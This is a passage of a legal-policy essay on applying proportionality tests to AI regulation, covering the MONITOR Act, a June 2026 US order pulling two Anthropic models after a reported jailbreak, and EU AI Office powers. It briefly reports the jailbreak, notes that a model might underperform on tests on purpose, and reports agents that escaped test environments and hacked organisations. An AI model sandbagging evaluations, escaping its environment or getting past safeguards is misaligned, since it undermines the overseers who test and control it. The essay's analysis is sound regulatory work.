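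The Fouchier case is weak authority for licensing AI models, since the only ruling on the main question no longer stands, but it is still instructive. Nobody doubted that a scientific paper is expression, so calling weights speech would not by itself exempt them from a European licence requirement. The public-domain exemption also did not cover Fouchier's new findings, because they would enter the public domain only once he published them. A developer seeking to release new weights would face the same problem.

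The uncertainty lasted for years, even though the speed of the decision made the burden look small. In 2016, a scientist planning similar work still couldn't know whether it would need a licence. Export rules can also obstruct people trying to prevent harm. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that American controls meant to keep bioweapons from spreading may be increasing the risk.

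### The MONITOR Act and the safeguards a licence needs

On 3 December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, promising "commonsense regulations" (press release, Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Congress had not passed the bill.

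Supporters can point out that the United States already had something similar without a statute. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described the Trump administration's framework for advanced models as de facto licensing and noted that the government had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. A public statute would clearly be better, because a restriction must rest on rules that people can read.

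Opponents of release limits can point to milder designs. The rival FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework in which a federal centre must test models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for American open weights, which would protect developers legally instead of requiring them to get another permission.

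The regulator's deadline illustrates why open and closed models need different rules. If the regulator misses it for a closed model, letting the developer proceed is sensible, because the company can withdraw the model if the tests later go badly. For an open model, the same rule could turn a staff shortage at the testing centre into a release that nobody can reverse. But a regulator with no deadline could ban a model by never answering. One compromise is a short automatic hold on open weights that the government can extend only by persuading a judge.

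American law already has rules for this kind of permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a system in which cinemas had to submit films to a censorship board before showing them, because the system lacked prompt decisions and put the burden of going to court on the exhibitor. Mark and Scher draw on that case and later ones for four safeguards:

- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
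- The authority decides promptly.
- The developer can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

Courts may not insist on these safeguards if a licence is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the speech is about. A test for bioweapon instructions is hard to describe as content-neutral. If a court applied strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher think the government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. They advise lawmakers to assume strong free-speech protection, even though they favour restricting dangerous models.

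Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections because nobody knows whether weights are speech. These protections would place little burden on a careful regulator, and would help a developer even if a court decided that weights are not speech. A European court would look for much the same protections at the necessity and balancing stages.

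The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be easiest to defend for open-weight models that are much more capable than those people can already download. It would be harder to defend for a closed model, which the regulator could order off the market later, or for an open model that only matches a foreign one. If the bill treated all three alike, a developer would have a good argument that a narrower licence would prevent nearly as much harm.

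## How would the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models fare?

The MONITOR Act would let a regulator stop a model's release, but in June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without any such law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

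### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June with classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted-access programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

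Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent the administration a report. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies also contacted officials.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried in News Times (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

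The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

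Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic made in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What each side says happened

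David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls after the company refused. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

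Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to Axios, an Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. on the Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat.

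Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. These specialists are well qualified to judge, but Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and security firms had lost a useful tool. The government may also have had evidence they hadn't seen.

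### What an American court would ask

American courts do not apply the four-stage test, so applying it to the order is a thought experiment. A US court would first ask whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order.

Under the US deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers chatbots, because a user receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code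 from it.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. But he also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials, which some sanctions laws protect.

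If a court reached the security question, it might defer to the government's prediction of harm, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland*. But there the Supreme Court deferred to Congress, which had passed a public statute, not to a private letter from one department.

In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. In August 2026 a US court ruled for Anthropic. The designation had a different legal basis from the export order, so the ruling does not settle whether the order was lawful. It does mean that a US court will not always side with the government when it claims that Anthropic is a security risk.

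### Was the aim legitimate?

If a British minister had sent the same letter to a British company, the company could invoke its rights to property and free expression, and its users could invoke their freedom to receive information. A British court would first ask whether any law allowed the minister to treat a chatbot's answer as an export. If none did, the order would fail before the court considered proportionality.

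If the order had a legal basis, it would probably pass the first stage, because keeping hackers and hostile states from obtaining a powerful cyber tool is an important aim. But it is difficult to establish that this was the order's aim. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

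A third motive may have been to punish Anthropic, which would be an illegitimate aim. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut its ties with the company, but Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A court would want the department's internal messages from 11 and 12 June, which would show what officials feared before they had to defend the decision.

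### Bank Mellat: why only one company?

Two UK Supreme Court rulings would push a British judge toward opposite conclusions at the second stage. The first case began in October 2009, when the Treasury ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) records that the bank had issued about $11 billion in letters of credit in the previous financial year, about a quarter of them for business passing through the UK. The bank estimated its lost revenue at $25 million a year.

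The judges struck down the order by five votes to four. Any bank that finances Iranian trade might end up paying for nuclear equipment, and the majority found that Bank Mellat posed no greater risk than comparable banks. Shutting out only Bank Mellat was therefore arbitrary, and disproportionate to anything the order could achieve. The Treasury had also defended the order in court on grounds that ministers had not given Parliament. The dissenting judges thought there were good reasons for leaving out the other banks, and would have allowed the Treasury more room for judgment.

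Anthropic could make nearly the same argument. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. If these abilities were the whole danger, the order took almost nothing away from attackers, who could use another model.

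The government's best reply is that those models are the wrong comparison. Officials said they worried that the jailbreak might unlock abilities that only Mythos had. One told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only company officials restrained. The Treasury ignored comparable rivals of Bank Mellat, but Anthropic may have had no comparable rival on 12 June.

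Independent testers could settle much of this by giving Fable 5 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot, and seeing whether the jailbreak helps. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named CAISI when members of Congress asked who assesses such risks for the government. A judge would therefore want to know whether CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before the letter was sent, and what it had concluded.

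### Shvidler: how much good must a restriction do?

The second British ruling is much more favourable to the government. Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, had business links with people close to the Russian elite. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Foreign Secretary froze his assets worldwide and made it a crime, with a few exceptions, for others to deal with him. The UK Supreme Court noted that people under these sanctions need not have done anything wrong. Also in March 2022, the Transport Secretary detained the *Phi*, a yacht belonging to the company Dalston Projects, in London. The yacht's ultimate owner, Sergei Naumenko, had no known political role.

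In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), all five judges upheld the detention of a yacht, and four upheld the freezing of Shvidler's assets. Nobody could show that either measure had influenced President Putin. The majority did not require such proof, because sanctions work together and the war in Ukraine was a grave threat. A measure needed only to make some plausible contribution. Detaining the yacht could keep charter income out of Russia, and sanctioning Shvidler could send a signal to others with similar connections.

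The majority gave ministers wide latitude because they are responsible for foreign policy and know more about it than judges. It accepted that the effect on Shvidler's family was drastic and indefinite, but thought sanctions often have to be severe to work. The family could apply for licences to pay for basic needs.

Lord Leggatt dissented on Shvidler. He found no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia, and described the government's case as "inadequate and lacking in credibility". He thought it oppressive to make a British citizen ask permission to spend his own money on food. He also argued that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether a measure strikes a fair balance. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) argues that this last criticism is partly unfair to the majority, which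 had said that a court must make its own assessment of proportionality.

On the majority's approach, the order against Fable 5 would pass the second stage. Nobody could use the jailbreak on the model while it was offline, which plausibly helped prevent cyberattacks even if other models could do similar work. Lord Leggatt would have wanted evidence that attackers gained something from Fable 5 that they could not easily get elsewhere.

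The government could also argue, as it did about Shvidler, that the order sent a signal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's June executive order on AI. But the executive order set up a voluntary scheme and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. A court should be reluctant to count companies' compliance as a benefit of the letter when the president had said the scheme was optional.

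### Was the later fix available on 12 June?

The new classifier looks like the obvious milder measure, because it stopped the reported technique and let everyone keep the model. But it did not exist on 12 June. A court should not fault the government for failing to choose a safeguard that engineers had yet to build. It could ask what else was possible that evening:

| Milder measure | Was it available on 12 June? |
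|---|---|
| Exempt Anthropic's foreign employees | Almost certainly, since the government did so two weeks later |
| Leave Mythos 5 with its vetted partners | Probably, unless there was evidence of Chinese access |
| Block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 for a few days | Only if Anthropic could widen its classifiers quickly |
| Suspend Fable 5 with a fixed end date | Yes |
| Add the new classifier | No |

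The ban on Mythos 5 is the hardest part to justify. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and its users were organisations Anthropic had vetted to receive its hacking abilities, so a weakness in Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The suspected Chinese access could have been a good reason, but the government would need evidence of it, and it could have started by excluding the partner it suspected.

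The ban on foreign employees may have made the problem worse. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

A temporary block on cybersecurity requests would have been much milder than a shutdown. Anthropic knew how to build a broad filter, because at launch it had blocked nearly all biology questions to Fable 5 while it prepared a more precise one. Engineers on both sides should be questioned about whether Anthropic could have built a broad filter for cybersecurity within hours, and whether the jailbreak would have defeated that filter too.

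Sacks's account matters most at this stage. If Anthropic refused to fix or pause the model, officials had tried a milder measure and could fairly say it had failed. If officials instead demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes and gave no details, they hadn't given the company a real chance to propose a repair. Call records and notes from that Friday should show which account is more accurate.

The restriction also has to remain necessary for as long as it lasts. If Anthropic had a working classifier after ten days, the remaining eight days would need a separate justification, such as time for CAISI to test it. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". The Treasury's power over Bank Mellat was better designed in this respect, because an order lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, and after a year in any case. The Treasury could also have chosen closer monitoring or regular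 reports before a complete ban.

### The cost to users and the missing reasons

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so the interference was widespread, but not necessarily severe. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The loss was greater for security teams. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) explains that they often use exploit demonstrations, like the one in Amazon's report, to understand and repair flaws. Businesses that had built the models into their products were neither warned nor consulted.

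On Alexy's scale, the result depends on the evidence. Assume that the shutdown was a certain and moderate interference (2), that a major cyberattack would be serious (4), and that the abstract weights are equal. If the evidence that the jailbreak made such an attack possible was plausible (1/2), then

W = 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1

This is a tie, so the order stands. If the government's evidence is only "not evidently false" (1/4), W is 2 and the order fails. Anthropic's tests matter because they could lower that evidence by one grade.

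The government never published that evidence. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. The answers would have given a court most of what it needed for the second and third stages.

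Bank Mellat also won on procedure, by six votes to three, because the Treasury had not given it a chance to respond before the order took effect. The UK Supreme Court held that fairness normally requires the government to consult a company it specifically targets, unless consultation would be impractical or would defeat the purpose. The government could argue that the matter was urgent on 12 June. It could also sensibly keep the jailbreak secret from the public. But it could not easily argue that telling Anthropic would have defeated the purpose, since Anthropic had to repair the flaw and withholding the details would only delay the repair.

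In the yacht case, the judges accepted a brief statement of reasons because it made clear which facts the owner had to contest. Lutnick's letter lacked that clarity. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals from every country, and it did not specify what military use the models had made possible. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it. That weakens the case for deference, because the judges in *Shvidler* deferred partly to the government's expertise.

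### Which ruling is closer?

After the first few days, *Bank Mellat* is a better guide to the order than *Shvidler*. The government would rely on *Shvidler* because that case also concerned national security and a threat that officials had to judge quickly. But the judges in *Shvidler* had no way to measure how freezing a bank account affects a president's war plans, whereas engineers can measure what a jailbreak adds to a model, and Anthropic did so within 18 days. Courts have less reason to accept a government's guess when someone can check it.

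A British court would therefore probably uphold a brief suspension of Fable 5 if the minister had a credible report of a serious jailbreak and had asked the company to fix it. It would probably strike down the ban on Anthropic's employees. It would probably also strike down the ban on vetted Mythos 5 users, unless the government proved its suspicion about China. The government would struggle to defend the full 18 days without a record of what officials were testing and when they expected to finish.

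## Can regulators and courts apply the test to AI in practice?

The 18 days of the June order are hard to judge without knowing what officials were testing and whether a quicker test would have been enough. The fullest attempt so far to apply proportionality to such choices came out of workshops at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator may make a developer run a particular test on its model, which is a narrower question than when a regulator may take a model off the market. Both lead authors wrote in a personal capacity, but they work at the AI Office, which is the most likely user of their method.

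### Choosing a test

A test is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria, to which the last column adds examples:

| Criterion | What it requires | A test that would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Conditions resemble those outside the laboratory | A hacking test that gives the model complete and tidy information |
| Sensitive | The score changes when the model's ability changes | One that every recent model passes |
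| Specific | The test measures an ability that matters to a particular route to harm | A general programming exam, if the fear is an attack on a power station |
| Rigorous | The measurement is valid and reliable | One that gives a different score each time |

At the necessity stage, the regulator compares the burdens of different tests. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time that a test takes. It also includes intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or an interruption of service. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Suppose, with invented scores, that a regulator can choose among four:

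| Test | Burden (staff days) | Information (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 60 |
| C | 15 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 90 |

Test C fails because B imposes a lighter burden and provides more information. The other three lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, where the regulator can get more information only by imposing a heavier burden. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier, for example by deciding whether 30 more points of information are worth another 50 days of work.

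The choice depends on how likely and severe the harm seems, how confident the evaluators are in that estimate, and how large the developer is. Mougan and colleagues also consider whether the developer caused its own difficulties. A company that left all its testing until the week before launch would have weak grounds to complain about being rushed.

A court would not normally choose the point itself. If it applied the light review used in *Gauweiler* and *Weiss*, the central-banking cases that Mougan and colleagues cite, it would intervene only when the burden clearly outweighed the benefit.

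### Three tests of hacking ability

The worked example in the article is about a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing tests measure roughly this ability:

| Test | What the model faces | Burden | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Selected pieces of code in which testers have planted flaws | Low | Failure suggests a low risk, but success shows little |
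| BountyBench | Tasks from across an attack, in conditions like those of professional security work | Higher, with several systems to set up | Where in an attack the model fails |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, which it must find and exploit | Apparently the highest | The most realistic and statistically reliable estimate |

Each method offers something the other two cannot match at the same cost, so all three pass the necessity stage. The regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require a more demanding test only if the model did well.

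This staged approach saves effort only when models fail the easy test. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably pass it, so the regulator would soon need the expensive tests. A failure is also reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

Mougan and colleagues leave three problems to further research: how much information a test must provide to be suitable, when two tests count as equally effective, and how to make tests less burdensome without making them less informative. The second looks the hardest. One test may be more realistic and another more reliable, and the more such qualities a regulator considers, the less often one test is better than another on all of them. The necessity step then rules out few tests. In the hacking example it ruled out none of the three methods, so the decision depended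 on balancing, which Mougan and colleagues concede requires a "normative judgment".

The method would still improve the record. An AI regulator could do much to meet its duty to give adequate reasons by writing down which tests it considered, what each would cost and why it chose the one it did.

### What the AI Office can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to act, in the extreme case by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Fines support all three powers. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to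 *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu).

An evaluation can be very intrusive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a demand for access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and specify the technical means and the deadline. But it may extend to the source code, the weights and everything the company's own employees can see, and the Commission may require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A court would want to know why access through the programming interface that customers use was not enough.

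The European Commission's power to take a model off the market has surprisingly few conditions. *Article 93*, in the Commission's online edition, requires any measure to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such requirement, although these measures are much more severe. Judges could interpret "necessary" to include one, since it would be strange to accept weaker evidence for a recall than for an order to reduce a risk.

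So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. Its information page calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that they went to more than 30 developers and covered security, copyright and transparency. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

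In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In early December it was still assessing the replies and had sent the companies only requests for information. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

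The requests are easy to justify, because the incidents really happened and answering questions is a small burden for a large company. A recall would be much harder to defend. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, so taking the models away from customers might do nothing to prevent another escape, whereas an order to improve the test environments would address the cause. The AI Act also exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents. If they are right, a court would rule against the Commission without considering proportionality.

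Many disputes may never reach a court. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations in a similar way. A company that has agreed to the terms has little reason to sue, and users who lose a capability take no part in the negotiation. The regulator would then have to apply the proportionality test to its own measures, which requires staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

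### Which stage decides real cases?

*Proportionality in Action* (2020), edited by Mordechai Kremnitzer, Talya Steiner and Andrej Lang, compares large samples of rulings by the highest courts of Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. It found that the six courts vary greatly in how they apply the same proportionality test.

Niels Petersen compared three of those courts in *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017). German judges often relied on balancing when they struck down a law, while Canadian and South African judges tended to find the fault at an earlier stage of the test. This fits the Canadian justice department's finding that Supreme Court cases are hardly ever decided by balancing. Petersen concluded that the test gives judges considerable discretion, but that their institutional position discourages them from using that discretion to take over policymaking.

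A developer challenging an AI rule in Canada would therefore do best to identify a milder measure and show that it works, while a developer challenging the same rule in Germany could put more effort into showing that the burden is excessive. However, the studies record which stage judges rely on in their written reasons, which may not be what persuaded them. A judge who thinks a ban is excessive can avoid an openly political judgment by holding that a milder measure would have been enough.

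### Secret evidence

A developer cannot respond to evidence it hasn't seen, but a government may have good reasons to keep its evidence about a model secret. Publishing a jailbreak would help people use it, and test results may contain a company's trade secrets.

The Commission's procedural regulation handles confidential evidence fairly well in cases that may end in a fine. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the documents on file without redactions, but they may not share the contents with the developer. Including technical experts is the most useful part, because a lawyer cannot tell whether a jailbreak reveals a new ability, but an engineer could suggest checking by trying it on other models.

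Under this arrangement, the Commission can still withhold a document from the outside experts if disclosure would do more harm than good, and its internal documents stay closed. A court would have to make sure the decisive evidence did not fall into either category.

British courts sometimes use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence on behalf of the excluded party but generally can't discuss it with them. In the Bank Mellat litigation, the UK Supreme Court held a short secret hearing and concluded that the secret material had made no difference. Judges should therefore be sceptical when a government says its best evidence is secret. At a minimum, the developer needs a summary of the alleged danger that is specific enough to answer, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not provide one.

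### Rulings slower than model releases

Pfizer lost its antibiotics licence in December 1998 but did not get a court ruling, which it lost, until 2002. If a case about a frontier model took that long, the model would be obsolete well before the ruling.

The Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But suing does not suspend a restriction, so a developer that wants it paused must ask for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the judgment. EU judges grant it only if the developer has an arguable case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and has an interest in pausing the restriction that outweighs the interests in keeping it. They seldom treat lost revenue as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it. The developer would have a better argument if it could show that it would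 permanently lose its place in the market.

The regulator can act much faster. The Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds, at first sight, that a developer has broken the Act. The regulation doesn't limit how long the measures last. In the later proceedings, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

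The best approach is to let the regulator act first but require it to go before a judge soon afterward. An emergency order could lapse after two or three weeks unless the regulator persuaded a court to extend it. By then, engineers would often know whether the reported flaw was serious, and the judge would need to decide only whether the evidence justified a few more weeks. A full ruling could follow later and guide the next case, even if the disputed model was no longer on sale.

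### Mild restrictions that add up

A developer might have to report its training runs, identify its customers, screen their requests and get permission to publish weights. A court that examined these duties separately could find each one mild and miss the combined burden.

The benefits are also easy to count twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four safeguards stops half of the attacks that get past the others:

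attacks stopped = 1 − (1/2)^4 ≈ 94%

Suppose four safeguards each independently stop half of all attacks. If a court assessed each safeguard as though the others did not exist, it would credit them with stopping 200% of attacks in total. If it counted only what each adds to the other three, about 6 percentage points, all four might fail the proportionality test even though together they stop nearly every attack. A court should instead make the government defend the whole package, and then ask whether the package would work nearly as well without its most burdensome part.

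Courts have some experience with judging the combined effect of several restrictions. In 2005 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld satellite tracking of a suspect whom the police were also watching by other means, but warned that the authorities must coordinate such measures so that they do not add up to total surveillance. Coordination is harder for AI because the duties may come from different legislatures. A European court cannot strike down a Californian reporting rule, but it could consider the rule when assessing how much an EU duty adds to a developer's workload. An EU regulator could reduce that workload by accepting a report the developer had already written for California.

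### Restrictions that outlive their reasons

A restriction can be proportionate when it begins and pointless a few months later, once anyone can download a model with the same ability. The law can address this with an expiry date or a duty to review. An expiry date is stricter because the restriction ends unless somebody justifies it again, but a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse. A duty to review avoids that risk, but officials can treat it as a formality.

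Under the EU's rules, the Commission may reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly. But neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation sets an end date for a restriction or obliges the Commission to revisit one when the danger shrinks. The Commission could fix this by including an end date and a duty to revisit the restriction in each decision.

Emergency orders against a single model should be short. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, which suggests a limit of about that length. The regulator would then have to compare the restricted model with what people can already download. A general rule, such as a compute threshold, could last longer, with a yearly review, because developers need time to plan.

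A legislature could also tie the end of a restriction to an event. A limit on a model's hacking abilities might lapse when an open model reaches the same score on a named test, unless the regulator shows that the limit still reduces the danger. This approach would work less well for restrictions meant to prevent loss of control. An attacker who has one model gains little from a second with the same abilities, but the second model could itself escape, so the spread of similar models does not remove that danger.

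### Acceptable risk as a rival standard

Safety law often limits how much risk may remain after the developer has taken precautions, rather than applying a proportionality test. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. These rules have yet to take effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

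Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the Commission's first draft, which required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the medical device rules, where the Commission had interpreted it as leaving no room for considering cost. Certifiers then complained that they did not know when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

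The wording of the standard makes a large difference. Suppose a precaution would prevent an expected €2 million of harm. A middle standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the table, this means more than three times the benefit, or €6 million in this case.

| Standard | Precaution costs €1 million | Costs €5 million | Costs €50 million |
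|---|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | Required | Required | Required |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Required | Required | Not required |
| Ordinary cost–benefit comparison | Required | Not required | Not required |

The last two standards resemble balancing, but they require the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas proportionality requires the government to show that its restriction is justified. When the evidence is unclear, as it is for loss of control, the developer loses under those standards, while the government may lose under proportionality.

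A calculation of the developer's costs can also leave out losses to other people. A very broad classifier costs a company little to run, so a cost–benefit comparison might justify requiring it even if it stopped thousands of researchers from working. The proportionality test includes their loss. The Parliament's draft would have reduced this problem because it provided for weighing precautions against the system's benefits.

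The two standards can work together because they apply to different people. A law can require developers to keep risks acceptable, and a court can use the proportionality test to review that law and the regulator's decisions under it. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think companies should not make that choice without detailed guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. Frontier model developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to set lenient criteria, so the AI Office would need to check them as carefully as the model's test results.
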